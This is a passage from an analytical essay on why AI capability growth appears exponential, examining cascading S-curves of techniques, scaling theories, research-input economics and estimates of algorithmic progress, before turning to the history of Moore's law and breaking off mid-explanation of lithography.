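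Gains in the time horizon might multiply because each technique can prevent a fraction of the failures that remain. Suppose a task is a chain of steps, and a model that fails any step fails the whole task. If the chance of failing a step is q, the model has an even chance of completing about 0.69/q steps. At a failure rate of 1%, that is 69 steps. A technique that prevents half of the remaining failures doubles the number of steps, whatever the failure rate was before. One that prevents seven-eighths of them multiplies the number by about 8, to 554, although accuracy per step rises only from 99% to 99.875%. *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* (Ge, Bastani and Bastani, 2026) cites work by Sinha and colleagues showing that shrinking gains in accuracy per step can produce exponential growth in task length.

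The gains don't simply multiply if a technique prevents only one kind of failure. If half of a model's failures come from misread instructions, preventing seven-eighths of those makes the horizon only 1.8 times as long, because the other failures remain. A second technique that prevents the same failures adds even less.

Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, tested whether gains multiply in pretraining. They changed one component of a small Transformer at a time and measured how much compute the model needed to reach a fixed level of performance. If the separate gains multiplied, the full set of improvements would make training 21.7 times as efficient as with an LSTM, an older type of network. The measured gain was 7.9 times, about two-thirds of the predicted gain on a logarithmic scale.

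A constant loss of this kind makes the line less steep without bending it. If overlap always removed a third of the doublings, a technique that gives an eightfold gain on its own would add a fourfold gain, and a seven-month doubling time would become 10.5 months. The line would bend if the overlap got worse with every technique added. Gundlach and colleagues' experiments measured training efficiency in models with fewer than 30 million parameters, so they don't show how pretraining, synthetic data and reinforcement learning combine in frontier models.

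### An eightfold gain every 21 months

Suppose each technique multiplies the time horizon by 8 and a new one arrives every 21 months. That is three doublings in 21 months, an average of one every seven months, which is about the long-run pace METR measured. Let each gain arrive gradually, as an S-curve in the logarithm of capability:

log₂ h(t) = log₂ h₀ + 3 × [σ(t/s) + σ((t − 21)/s) + σ((t − 42)/s) + …]

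Here t is the time in months. Each technique eventually contributes three doublings and has contributed half of that by its midpoint, which falls in month 0 for the first technique, month 21 for the second, and so on. s sets how gradually the gains come. A technique takes about 4.4 × s months to go from 10% to 90% of its gain.

In the first case, s = 5.25, so each technique takes about 23 months to go from 10% to 90% of its gain, and the techniques overlap a great deal. Halfway between two midpoints, the older technique has delivered 88% of its gain and the newer one 12%. Neither is growing at full speed, but together they give 86% of the average growth rate. At a midpoint, one technique is growing at its fastest and its neighbours add a little, which brings the total to 114% of the average. The growth rate therefore stays within about 14% of its average, even though every technique speeds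 up, slows down and stops.

With s = 2.1, each technique takes about nine months to go from 10% to 90% of its gain. The techniques barely overlap, since each has delivered 99% of its gain before the next has delivered more than 1%. The growth rate now swings between roughly 0.13 and 2.5 times its average. The horizon grows almost sixfold in the fast half of each 21-month cycle and by less than 40% in the slow half.

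Even so, the horizon stays within a factor of about 1.5 of the straight line. The slow stretches are too short for it to fall far behind, and each fast stretch makes up the loss. In the extreme case, where each technique delivers its whole gain overnight, the horizon jumps from 1.5 doublings below the line to 1.5 above it, so it is never off by more than a factor of 2.8.

| Time from 10% to 90% of a gain | Growth rate, relative to average | Doubling time at that moment | Greatest distance from the line |
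|---|---|---|---|
| 23 months | 0.86 to 1.14 | 6.1 to 8.1 months | 1.05 times |
| 9 months | 0.13 to 2.5 | 2.8 to 53 months | 1.5 times |
| Overnight | zero between jumps | none | 2.8 times |

A factor of 1.5 is less than the error on many single measurements, including METR's estimate for Claude Opus 4.6. A straight line fitted to four such nine-month bursts over seven years would have an R² of about 0.99, even with perfect measurements. We therefore can't tell from the METR chart whether progress came steadily or in bursts separated by long lulls.

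### A list of techniques that is fixed from the start

Ge and colleagues also multiply S-curves together, but they reach a much less hopeful conclusion. Their Theorem 3.1 describes capability f at time x as a product of k techniques:

f(x) = σ(x − α) × σ(x − 2α) × … × σ(x − kα)

The inflection points are evenly spaced, α apart, with α at least 2. The theorem divides the history of f into three periods:

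- Before time 0, f grows exponentially, in proportion to e^(kx).
- Between the first and last inflection points, it grows more and more slowly, roughly as exp(−(α/2) × (k − x/α)²).
- After the last one, it levels off, somewhere between 1/4 and its ceiling of 1.

The growth rate shows why. Long before its inflection point, σ(x − iα) is almost exactly e^(x − iα), so technique i adds 1 to the growth rate of f. Long after that point, σ is almost exactly 1 and the technique adds nothing. The total is

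growth rate = [1 − σ(x − α)] + [1 − σ(x − 2α)] + … + [1 − σ(x − kα)]

which is roughly the number of techniques that have not yet levelled off. With three techniques and α = 10, it goes as follows:

| Time x | Techniques still growing | Growth rate of f | Doubling time, if it starts at 7 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3 | 3 | 7 months |
| 15 | 2 | 2 | 10.5 months |
| 25 | 1 | 1 | 21 months |
| 35 | 0 | close to 0 | growth has nearly stopped |

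On a logarithmic chart, this is a line that gets flatter at each inflection point. It flattens because the list of techniques is fixed from the start. All three are already growing exponentially at time 0, including the one that matures last, and no fourth is ever added. Applied literally to language models, the theorem would imply that reasoning training raised the growth rate in 2019 as much as pretraining did. Adding a fourth technique to the list would also retroactively raise the early growth rate from 3 to 4.

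In the worked example, each S-curve is in the logarithm of capability, so a technique that hasn't arrived yet multiplies capability by 1 and has no effect on growth. This is closer to how Ge and colleagues explain their own idea in words: as one technology levels off, another improves rapidly and keeps the exponential going. It is also closer to the equation they fitted to METR's data in order to forecast a plateau:

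h = γ₁ × h_base × (1 + γ₂ × h_reasoning)

Here h_base and h_reasoning are a model's basic and reasoning abilities, and γ₁ and γ₂ are constants. Without reasoning training, h_reasoning is zero and the bracket equals 1. If h_reasoning follows an S-curve from 0 to 1 and γ₂ is 7, the bracket rises from 1 to 8, so reasoning training acts as one eightfold technique, much like those in the worked example.

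The two sides can therefore agree on the arithmetic, but they disagree about whether new techniques will keep appearing. Ge and colleagues' equation includes only two techniques, so growth ends when both have levelled off, whereas the worked example adds new ones endlessly. Ge and colleagues acknowledge that exponential progress in their model ends if breakthroughs stop, and that judging whether to expect another one as large as reasoning requires knowledge of the field. They also consider continued exponential growth plausible.

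### Many small improvements or a few large ones

The worked example gets its regularity partly from assuming that techniques arrive on schedule. If there are enough small improvements, progress can be steady without any schedule. Suppose improvements of equal size arrive at random, independently of one another, at an average of n a year. The number in any one year then typically differs from n by about √n, so

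typical variation in yearly progress = √n / n = 1/√n

Progress typically varies by 10% from year to year when it comes from 100 small improvements a year, and by 50% when it comes from four. If the only improvements were techniques that each gave an eightfold gain and arrived at random, once every 21 months on average, 56% of calendar years would have none.

The independence of the sources of improvement matters as much as their number. If the yearly contributions of 100 sources have a correlation of only 0.1 with one another, the total varies by 33%, compared with 10% if they were independent, and adding thousands more sources hardly reduces that variation. A shortage of chips or a mistaken idea that every developer shares could slow many lines of research at once.

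The sizes of the improvements matter too, because one very large improvement can outweigh the rest. Gundlach and colleagues estimated that two innovations produced 88% of the gain in pretraining efficiency between 2012 and 2023, measured on a logarithmic scale. The switch from LSTMs to Transformers produced 72%, and most of the rest came from a correction to how developers divide compute between a larger model and more training text. A total this lopsided varies about as much as one made of two equal improvements, so averaging can't explain a smooth trend here. The researchers conclude that algorithmic progress has come more in bursts than a smooth exponential suggests.

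A single breakthrough can produce growing gains over many years as developers train larger models. In Gundlach and colleagues' experiments, the Transformer's advantage over the LSTM was 7.9-fold at a modest level of performance and 29-fold at a more demanding one. Extrapolated to the compute budgets of 2017, it was about 77-fold. In the worked example, this corresponds to a technique with a long, gentle S-curve that overlaps with its successors. The extrapolation covers a very large range. The estimated total gain of 3,360-fold is also smaller than the 22,000-fold gain in an earlier study, so the count could be missing many small improvements.

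The number of improvements also depends on how finely one divides them. Reasoning training counts as one breakthrough, but developers then improved its tasks, rewards, numerical precision and answer length. A large idea followed by hundreds of refinements gives a more gradual rise than the idea would alone. *Accelerating Socio-Technological Evolution* argues that innovations differ so much in size and how fast they spread that their S-curves should add up to almost random-looking fluctuations around the trend, rather than regular waves.

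### Skills learned in steps

The same averaging may happen inside a single model. Under the scaling law for pretraining, a language model's loss falls smoothly as a power of its size and of the amount of training text, yet some particular abilities appear suddenly. Michaud, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling*, proposed an explanation for both, based on three hypotheses:

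1. What a model must learn consists of separate skills and pieces of knowledge, called quanta, and the model either has each one or doesn't.
2. Some are more useful than others, and models learn them in order of usefulness.
3. How often each one is needed follows a power law, so the kth most common is needed in a share of cases proportional to k^−(α+1).

Suppose every missing quantum does the same damage whenever it is needed. The avoidable loss of a model that has learned the first n quanta is then proportional to how often it needs one of the others:

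(n + 1)^−(α+1) + (n + 2)^−(α+1) + … ≈ n^−α / α

This is a smooth power law, even though each quantum comes all at once, because the nth quantum removes only about α/n of the remaining avoidable loss. With α = 0.4, the hundredth quantum removes 0.4% of it. If every quantum takes up the same number of parameters, n grows in proportion to model size, and the avoidable loss falls as the same power of size.

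Michaud and colleagues built an artificial task to check that this could happen in a real neural network. Each example was a string of 0s and 1s. One part of the string showed which of 500 subtasks applied, and the network had to work out whether three particular digits in the rest of the string added up to an odd or an even number. Each subtask used its own three digits, so solving one didn't solve the others. The most common subtask made up about 35% of the examples, and the hundredth about one in 1,800. The network made no progress on a subtask for a while and then learned it quickly. It learned different subtasks at different times, and the average loss fell along a smooth power law.

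*Emergence and scaling laws in SGD learning of shallow neural networks* (2025) derives a similar result mathematically. When a simple network learns many tasks in parallel, each abruptly and at its own time, the total error follows a power law if the task strengths also follow one.

The evidence from real language models is weaker. Michaud and colleagues examined the Pythia models, a family of different sizes trained on the same text. Models suddenly became able to predict some words at a certain size, but predictions of most words improved at several sizes. That could mean most words depend on many quanta, or that learning is gradual. They also took 10,000 correct predictions from the smallest model and grouped those that seemed to rely on the same skill. The sizes of the groups fell off with an exponent of about −1.24, while the theory predicted −1.08. The uncertainty was at least 0.2,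 so the match is only rough. Michaud and colleagues say their riskiest assumption is probably that everything a model learns is discrete.

Later work partly supports the quantization model. *Neural Dynamics as the Composition of Quantized Units* (2026) cites a study that broke down a language model's loss by groups of examples and found breakthroughs that the average had hidden. But *Physics of Skill Learning* (2025) reports that the quantization model usually underestimates how fast loss falls with more training steps. It proposes a rival "domino" model, in which learning one skill sets off the learning of the next.

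The quantization model shows how sudden steps can add up to a smooth curve, which may explain why scaling up one technique gives steady returns. It doesn't explain why new techniques keep appearing. The quanta are already in the training text, and larger models learn more of them in order, but researchers have to invent each new technique.

### Why should the next technique arrive on time?

The strongest objection to explaining the trend by a series of S-curves is that the arithmetic doesn't guarantee a new technique will arrive when the old one runs out. The worked example simply assumed that one arrives every 21 months, which leaves unexplained why breakthroughs would come so regularly.

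If new techniques stopped arriving in the gentler version of the example, growth would soon slow. At the midpoint of the last technique, the horizon would still be growing slightly faster than average. Ten and a half months later, it would be growing at 43% of the average rate, and after 21 months at 7%. After that midpoint, the horizon would only about triple.

Other fields have also advanced through a series of techniques that each levelled off. Astral Codex Ten's *The Sigmoids Won't Save You* describes how three or four generations of engines, beginning with propellers, raised the airspeed record. Each improved until it reached its limits and a better type replaced it. The last type levelled off at about 3,500 kilometres an hour. Nobody had enough economic reason to develop a successor, and the record still stands. Someone could have drawn the earlier generations as a cascade of S-curves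 too, but could not have told from the drawing that no new curve would follow the last one.

A late technique can also delay progress permanently. Suppose one arrives seven months late in the worked example. If the later techniques still arrive on their original dates, the horizon returns to the old trend line. But if each technique arrives 21 months after the one before, the rest of the trend line shifts seven months later, and the horizon stays at half what it would have been.

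Evidence from other technologies favours the second pattern. Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, studied the costs of 53 technologies and compared two ways of describing an exponential trend:

fixed line: yₜ = y₀ + μt + eₜ

random walk with drift: yₜ = yₜ₋₁ + μ + nₜ

Here y is the logarithm of the cost, μ is the average change per period, and eₜ and nₜ are random shocks. Shocks around a fixed line don't carry over to the next year, but in a random walk each year starts where the last one ended, so the shocks add up and nothing pulls the cost back to its old path. The random walk gave more accurate forecasts on average, especially over short periods. Each technology's average pace was still fairly consistent over the long term, and sudden changes of trend were too small and rare to make forecasting useless.

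In the worked example, then, irregular arrivals would mostly change the slope of the line. Suppose the gaps between techniques average 21 months but typically vary by seven months in either direction, each independently. Four gaps would then typically take between 70 and 98 months. The horizon would double 12 times in that period, so the average doubling time would be between 5.8 and 8.2 months. In either case, an observer looking back would see a fairly straight line and might think a law had set its slope.

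Other research finds much longer and less regular waits. In *Predicting the Path of Technological Innovation*, Sood, James and colleagues (2012) followed the best commercial products in 25 technologies, from light bulbs to data cables. They proposed a "Step And Wait" model, in which performance stays flat for a while and then jumps, with waits and jumps of varying size. They tested it against exponentials, S-curves and other models by predicting each technology's last five years. Step And Wait's median error, on a logarithmic scale, was 0.20, compared with 0.45 for an exponential and 0.27 for a logistic S-curve. Even a forecast of no change did better than the exponential, with an error of 0.24. When the models could also use information such as the number of competing technologies, Step And Wait still had the lowest error on this measure but tied for first on percentage error.

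The typical size of each step and the wait between steps varied widely between technologies. Incandescent bulbs improved by about 12% at a time, with almost 20 years between steps. Optical fibre improved about ninefold every 1.9 years, close to the pace of the worked example. Large steps at short intervals are possible, but they were the exception among these 25 technologies. The study measured products within one technology, whereas each frontier AI model combines several techniques, which should smooth out some of the steps.

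### Conditions for a straight line

A series of S-curves makes a nearly straight line on a logarithmic chart only if all of the following hold.

- **The gains multiply.** They can overlap, as long as the overlap doesn't get worse with each new technique.
- **The gains don't shrink, or smaller ones come faster.** If the first technique gave three doublings and each later one gave half as many as the one before, the total would approach six doublings, a 64-fold gain, however many techniques followed. The cascade would then be one large S-curve. *Forecasting* (2020), a review of forecasting methods, notes that a large S-curve can often be broken down into a cascade of smaller ones. To keep the line straight, techniques worth half as many doublings would have to arrive twice as often.
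- **New techniques arrive at a steady average rate.** A few large ones need fairly regular timing, while many small, independent ones can arrive at random. Growing research budgets, a shared expected pace or competition might each help to keep the rate steady.
- **The gaps aren't much longer than the time a technique takes to pay off.** Longer gaps leave flat stretches, and if these last for years, even rough measurements will reveal them.

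To match recent progress, new techniques would have to arrive more often or bring larger gains. At the doubling time of about 3.6 months that METR reported in November 2026, an eightfold technique would have to arrive every 11 months. If a new technique still arrived only every 21 months, each would have to bring a gain of about 57 times.

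## Does steady growth in computing power, money and staff explain the pattern?

A series of techniques makes a straight line only if new ones keep arriving at a steady average rate. The simplest explanation for this rate is that breakthroughs result from developers' spending on chips, staff and experiments, which grows by a roughly constant percentage each year. On this view, nobody can predict which technique will come next, but the overall pace follows from the budget.

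### The research-growth equation

Economists usually describe the progress of research with an equation that Charles Jones introduced in 1995. Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho (2024), in *Estimating Idea Production*, survey ways of fitting it to data. It can be written as

(1/A) × dA/dt = θ × S^λ × A^(−β)

The left side is the growth rate of A, the level of technology. For AI, A usually stands for the efficiency of training: if A doubles, a developer needs half as much training compute to reach the same capability. The other symbols are:

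- S, the research input, such as the number of researchers or the compute they have for experiments
- λ, which sets how much extra input speeds up research at a given moment. If λ is 0.5, it takes four times the input to double the pace, perhaps because researchers duplicate one another's work
- β, which sets how quickly progress gets harder. If β is 1, each doubling of A halves the growth rate that the same input can buy
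- θ, a constant

Suppose S grows at a constant rate n, and call the growth rate of A g. Taking the logarithm of both sides and differentiating gives

(1/g) × dg/dt = λn − βg

If g is below λn/β, the right side is positive and growth speeds up. If g is above λn/β, growth slows down. It therefore settles at

g = λn/β

So exponential growth in inputs produces exponential progress, even though each improvement is harder to find than the last. For example, if λ/β is 0.5 and inputs double every year, A doubles every two years. After ten years, inputs have grown 1,024-fold and A 32-fold. If inputs then stopped growing, progress would continue but keep slowing. With β equal to 1, the next doubling of A would take 2.9 years and the one after that 5.8.

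The equation describes an average pace, which is compatible with breakthroughs. Erdil and his co-authors show this with Stockfish, a chess program that volunteers have improved for years. Between 2013 and 2024 its efficiency rose gradually with small fluctuations, apart from a clear jump in 2020, when its developers introduced neural networks.

### How fast the inputs have grown

*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) collects estimates of several inputs to AI research. Redwood Research's *What's going on with AI progress and trends?* (2025) adds figures for spending and the price of computing.

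| Input | Growth in a year |
|---|---|
| Training compute of leading models, since 2010 | 4 to 5 times |
| Spending on training compute | 2.6 times |
| Computing power per dollar | 1.35 times |
| Total capacity of the world's AI chips | 3.3 times |
| Staff at leading developers, 2023 to 2025 | 2 to 3 times |

Together, growth in spending and in computing power per dollar would increase training compute about 3.5-fold a year. Training compute grew faster than that, partly because training runs got longer, but developers can't keep lengthening them indefinitely.

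AI developers use most of their research compute for work other than the final training of released models. In 2024, OpenAI used about 90% of its research compute for experiments and other training that the public never saw directly. More compute therefore lets researchers test more ideas as well as train larger final models.

Cunningham and colleagues assume, as a rough calibration, that research effort and training efficiency have both tripled each year, which makes λ/β about 1. But because they calculated this ratio from the trend, it can't be evidence that the inputs caused the trend. Any two quantities that grow at steady percentage rates make straight lines on a logarithmic chart, whether or not one causes the other to grow. Erdil and colleagues found that data on inputs often don't significantly improve the equation's fit.

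### From compute to the time horizon

Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, extended the equation to METR's time horizon. They assumed that the horizon depends on training compute multiplied by efficiency, and that compute for experiments is the only input to research. If both kinds of compute grow at rate n, then

growth rate of the horizon = γ × (1 + λ/β) × n

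Here γ is the percentage by which the horizon rises when training compute rises by 1%. In the bracket, the 1 represents larger training runs, and λ/β represents better methods found through experiments. If γ and λ/β stay the same, halving the growth rate of compute halves the growth rate of the horizon.

For OpenAI's models from 2018 to 2025, compute and the horizon both rose along nearly straight lines with almost the same slope. For evidence that didn't rely on trends over time, the researchers also compared models within two families, Meta's Llama 3.1 and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5. Models in each family were trained with nearly the same methods but different amounts of compute. Across about four orders of magnitude, the logarithm of the horizon rose roughly in line with the logarithm of compute. A single slope for both families explained 91% of the variation within them, and 95% after a correction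 for models trained on too little or too much text for their size.

This comparison is better evidence that compute matters than the matching trends are, because it largely holds the methods constant. But it covers only two families, and the researchers inferred most of the horizons from other benchmarks. It also supports only the part of the formula about larger training runs. The formula still assumes that experiments produce new methods at a predictable rate.

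### Two changes that outweighed the rest

Gundlach and colleagues altered a small Transformer one component at a time and found that most improvements had only a modest effect on training efficiency. The largest gain came from moving normalisation, which keeps the numbers inside a network within a stable range, from after each layer to before it. This made training 87% more efficient. A newer way of representing word order added 44%, a newer activation function 17%, and newer schedules for the learning rate less than 5%. Undoing four such refinements together reduced efficiency by a factor of only 1.33. Even with published estimates for improvements the team couldn't test, including better data, the total gain for small models was less than 100-fold, far short of the 22,000-fold gain in the earlier study.

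They then trained Transformers and LSTMs of many sizes on the same text and fitted a curve to the best loss each design reached with a given amount of compute:

L − 1.9 = a × C^(−α)

C is training compute, a is a constant, and 1.9 is an estimate of the loss that no model can avoid. The exponent α was 0.093 for the modern Transformer and 0.067 for the LSTM, so the Transformer gained more from extra compute. To match a Transformer trained with compute C, an LSTM needs more compute by a factor proportional to

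C^(0.093/0.067 − 1) = C^0.39

Each tenfold increase in compute therefore makes the Transformer's advantage about 2.4 times as large.

The "Chinchilla rebalancing" was the other change that mattered more at larger scale. In 2020, Kaplan and colleagues had recommended putting most additional compute into a larger model. For 100 times the compute, their formula called for about 29 times as many parameters but only 3.5 times as much text. In 2022, Hoffmann and colleagues showed with a model called Chinchilla that increasing both roughly tenfold worked better. Following the 2020 formula wasted more and more compute as budgets grew.

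Gundlach and colleagues extrapolated these effects to a training run of 1.3 × 10^22 operations, the 2023 value on a trend line for notable AI models. At that scale, the switch to Transformers improved efficiency 352-fold, the rebalancing 3.7-fold, and everything else they counted 2.6-fold. Multiplied together, these give the total of about 3,360-fold.

That total is very sensitive to how the results are extrapolated, because the experiments used at most about 10^18 operations, less than a ten-thousandth of the compute in the extrapolation. If the gap between the two exponents is 25% smaller or larger, the total becomes 485-fold or 35,860-fold, even if the curves still match the experiments at 10^16 operations. The two changes made up most of the gain in every version, so that finding is less sensitive to the extrapolation. But the experiments didn't test better training data, and the study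 doesn't cover advances after 2023, including reasoning training.

### Why such techniques make progress follow compute

Researchers invent a scale-dependent technique once, but its benefit grows each time developers increase compute. If developers trained a series of models with the same Transformer design, each with more compute than the last, Gundlach and colleagues calculate that the models' efficiency compared with LSTMs would grow about 63% a year. That growth would look like a steady stream of discoveries, even though researchers had discovered nothing new. Compared with a slightly simpler Transformer, the models' efficiency wouldn't grow at all.

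An invention is sudden, but most of its benefit arrives gradually, at the pace of compute growth. This may be the best explanation, based on growing inputs, of how rare breakthroughs produce a smooth line.

More compute can also make an idea worth using. Epoch AI suggests that reasoning training and training on human feedback would probably have been a waste of time on a model as small as GPT-2. Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities* gives the example of multi-query attention, a way to save memory that researchers first tested mainly on small models. If techniques become useful at different scales, steadily growing compute could bring them into use one after another.

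Cunningham and colleagues illustrate an extreme form of this dependence with the formula

capability = min(A, T) × T

where A is the quality of the algorithms, T is training compute, and min(A, T) is whichever is smaller. If A is 1,000 and T is 10, capability is 100, and better algorithms add nothing. Raising T to 100 increases capability to 10,000.

They also point out that algorithms' dependence on growing compute may be partly a choice. Researchers who expect ever larger training runs have good reason to look for methods that work well in them. With a fixed amount of compute, they might have found other methods that got more out of small runs. Past progress may therefore make this dependence look greater than it has to be.

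### Why estimates of algorithmic progress differ

Algorithmic progress is usually measured as the factor by which the training compute needed to reach a given capability falls each year. In February 2026, Epoch AI compared several estimates, including a high one by the researcher Aaron Scher, and gave its own best guess.

| Estimate | Efficiency gain in a year | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Gundlach and colleagues, pretraining | 2.1 times | 1.8 to 2.6 |
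| The study behind the 22,000-fold figure, pretraining | 3 times | 1.5 to 64 |
| Whitfill and colleagues, mostly pretraining | 3.5 times | 2 to 40 |
| Redwood Research, practical tasks | 4.5 times | none given |
| Ho and colleagues, mostly pretraining | 6 times | 1 to 50 |
| Epoch AI, all training | 10 times | 2 to 50 |
| Scher, mostly pretraining | 20 times | 2 to 200 |

The first range reflects only the 25% change in the gap between exponents, so it is much too narrow to show the full uncertainty.

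Part of the disagreement is about what to count as algorithmic progress. A study of pretraining loss misses most of the benefit of reinforcement learning, which can make a model far better at practical tasks without improving how well it predicts text. Most estimates also count better data as algorithmic progress, although developers now spend billions of dollars on data. Some of the measured progress may therefore come from higher spending.

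The estimates also depend on how much capability extra compute would have bought without better methods. In Ho and colleagues' method,

yearly efficiency gain = exp(Δb/k)

where Δb is the yearly rise in the capability index at constant compute, and k is the rise in the index for each unit of log compute. With Δb at 0.297 and k at 0.168, the gain is about sixfold. If compute buys less capability, k is smaller, and the same improvement in methods counts as a larger saving of compute. The researchers estimated k from three generations of Llama models. Using Llama 2 alone gave a fourfold gain, and Llama 3.1 alone gave a 20-fold one.

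Other methods compare models that reach the same capability with less compute, and these can be badly wrong when there are few models to compare. GPT-5 came out about a month after xAI's Grok 4, performed similarly, and used around a fifth of the training compute. If that fivefold reduction were repeated every month, the compute needed would fall by a factor of 5¹², or about 244 million, in a year. Estimates can also be wrong if they count the compute used to train a small distilled model but not the compute used to train the larger model it learned from.

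How much progress comes from compute and how much from better methods is just as disputed. *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson, 2026) estimated how training compute, release date and developer each affected the scores of 809 models on MMLU-Pro, a broad multiple-choice test. The models were released from late 2022 to early 2025. Progress shared by all developers made compute 7.5 times as effective over the period, or about 3.5 times as effective each year. At the frontier, however, compute explained 80% to 90% of performance. Better methods mattered more for small models. Among major developers, the compute needed for a modest score fell 50-fold.

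Redwood Research reached nearly the opposite conclusion in May 2025. It attributed most of the previous two years' progress to better algorithms, and judged that a new model trained with only as much compute as GPT-4 wouldn't be much worse than o3.

The choice of models explains some of this conflict. Mertens and colleagues compared Meta's Llama 2 70B with GPT-4.5, whose training compute was almost 5,000 times as large. At the usual growth rate of 4.5-fold a year, compute would have grown only about 11-fold in the 19 months between them. Llama 2 was well behind GPT-4, which was already available, and GPT-4.5 was unusually large and had no reasoning training. Compute would probably have explained much less of the improvement from GPT-4 to o3. A multiple-choice test also captures less of the benefit of reinforcement learning than long software tasks do.

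### Can inputs explain the faster pace since 2024?

Steady growth in inputs has more trouble explaining the change of slope around 2024 than the long straight stretch before it. In the research-growth equation, the growth rate of progress doubles only if the growth rate of inputs doubles, so inputs that used to triple every year would have to start growing ninefold every year.

When the time horizon doubled every seven months, it grew about 3.3-fold a year, the same rate as the total capacity of AI chips. At METR's latest doubling time of 3.6 months, it grows tenfold a year. None of the estimates above of total compute, spending or staff shows a comparable acceleration. Growth in training compute may even have slowed. Epoch AI observed in February 2026 that capabilities had improved over the previous year without much increase in training compute. Estimates of training compute are uncertain,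 however, because developers have disclosed little about it since 2024.

Growth in inputs would also have had to speed up well before the results did. If inputs went from tripling each year to growing ninefold each year, and λ were 0.5, efficiency would take about a year to get halfway to its new growth rate.

The date of the acceleration is too uncertain to show whether it came with reasoning models. Ho and colleagues' capability index rose almost twice as fast after April 2024 (0.689 units a year) as before (0.352), and April was several months before the first reasoning models. But when the researchers tested their method on artificial data with no acceleration, it still detected one 38% of the time on average. Epoch AI's comparison of eight curves is better evidence that the faster pace came with reasoning models.

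Someone who favors the inputs explanation could reply that the totals don't show the inputs that mattered. For example, compute for reinforcement learning rose tenfold in the months between o1 and o3. Inference compute also rose steeply, but Whitfill and colleagues leave it out of their figures. Erdil and colleagues warn that a narrow measure of a new field's inputs can grow much faster than a broad one because it starts from a lower base.

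Those narrower inputs did accelerate, but largely because reasoning training had begun to work. Their growth helps explain why progress was so fast after the breakthrough, but not why the breakthrough came in 2024 instead of 2022 or 2026.

A breakthrough could also have changed how much progress the same inputs produce. In the formula for the time horizon, a technique that raises γ makes the line steeper even if compute keeps growing at its old rate. The switch from LSTMs to Transformers was such a change, raising the exponent on compute by 39%. Reasoning training would have needed a larger effect, roughly doubling γ × (1 + λ/β), to explain the new slope by itself.

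Kwa and colleagues raised a similar possibility in 2025. They thought training models to act as agents might use compute more efficiently than pretraining as tasks got longer, which would speed up the trend. Or it might give a one-time boost that would fade once developers had made the easy gains. They considered a speed-up more likely, and growth has stayed fast since. A direct test would compare reasoning models trained by the same methods with different amounts of compute, as Whitfill and colleagues did for Llama and Qwen.

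Work done by AI systems is another input that may now be growing quickly. OpenAI reported that the share of its research compute used for AI coding rose 100-fold in the six months to July 2026, but this increase came too late to explain a change in 2024.

Growing inputs explain a steady slope well but a sudden change in it poorly. The equation also takes the growth of S as given, when that growth depends on how much developers and investors decide to spend. AI developers' revenue has grown about threefold a year, but outside investors still pay for much of their spending because they expect progress to continue. Steady progress may therefore be as much a cause of growing funding as a result of it.

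## How did Moore's law set a common pace for the chip industry?

Firms decide how much to spend on research partly by guessing how fast other firms will advance. The chip industry is the best-documented case. For about half a century, its leading firms planned around a shared expectation that the number of transistors on a chip would double roughly every two years, and they kept increasing their research spending to make that happen. This expectation set a coordinating pace, which is a rate of improvement that separate firms expect of one another and plan to meet.

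### From one year to two

A transistor is a tiny electrical switch, and a chip holds many of them on one piece of silicon. In 1965 Gordon Moore, then head of research at Fairchild Semiconductor, noticed that the number of components on the most economical chips had doubled about every year since 1959. He explained that a chip cost much the same to make however many components it held, so adding more made each component cheaper, until the chip became so complex that too many copies were faulty. Better manufacturing raised the number of components a chip could hold before faults outweighed the savings, from about 10 in 1962 to 50 in 1965. Moore predicted that it would reach 65,000 by 1975.

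In 1975, by then at Intel, he looked back at the forecast. Tuomi, in *The Lives and Death of Moore's Law*, explains how Moore divided the growth since 1959 into three factors:

20 × 32 × 100 = 64,000

The most complex chips had become 20 times larger, and finer lines let manufacturers pack components 32 times more densely. Moore attributed the remaining factor of 100 to "circuit and device cleverness", such as better layouts and better isolation between components. Size contributed 4.3 doublings, finer lines 5 and cleverness 6.6, for a total of about 16 doublings in 16 years.

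Moore thought there was little left to gain from cleverness. The other two factors alone had given 9.3 doublings in 16 years, or one every 21 months, and he predicted that by the end of the decade the count would double about every two years. This became the usual form of Moore's law. The popular figure of 18 months comes from his colleague David House, who was describing chip performance, which improved because transistors became faster as well as more numerous.

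### What kept the count rising

For decades the main method was to shrink everything together. Robert Dennard and his team at IBM showed in 1974 why this worked so well. The power a transistor uses in switching is roughly

P = C × V² × f

where C is its capacitance (how much charge it must move per volt), V is the supply voltage and f is how often it switches. If an engineer reduces every dimension and the voltage to 0.7 of their old values, C falls to 0.7 and V² to 0.49, while the transistor can switch 1.4 times as fast. P therefore falls to 0.49, and so does the transistor's area. Twice as many transistors fit in the same space and run faster, yet the chip gets no hotter.

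This stopped working in the early 2000s. Engineers could no longer lower the voltage much, because a transistor at very low voltage doesn't switch off properly and leaks current. With V fixed, P stays the same while the area halves, so a chip that used the faster switching would produce twice as much heat per square millimetre in each generation. Other parts of the transistor were reaching their limits too, and manufacturers needed a series of new techniques to keep improving chips.

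Strained silicon, which Intel put into production in 2003, dealt with the loss of speed. Slightly stretching or squeezing the silicon crystal lets charge move through it more easily, so a transistor carries more current at the same size and voltage.

New gate materials followed in 2007. The gate is the electrode that switches a transistor on and off, and a layer of insulation separates it from the channel where the current flows. By then this layer was only about five atoms thick, and current leaked straight through it. The gate's control over the channel depends on

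capacitance per unit area = κ × ε₀ / d

where d is the thickness of the insulation, κ is a property of the material and ε₀ is a physical constant. κ is 3.9 for silicon dioxide, the traditional insulator, and about 20 for materials based on hafnium. The new layer could therefore be five times as thick, which blocked most of the leakage, and still control the channel equally well. Intel changed the gate itself from silicon to metal at the same time because the old gates worked badly with the new insulator.

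As channels got shorter, a gate on top could no longer shut off the current flowing deeper. The FinFET, which Intel began selling in 2012, turns the channel into a thin upright fin with the gate around three sides.

Extreme ultraviolet lithography solved a problem in printing the patterns. Lithography machines project a circuit pattern onto silicon with light, and the finest line they can print in one exposure is about

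k₁ × λ / NA

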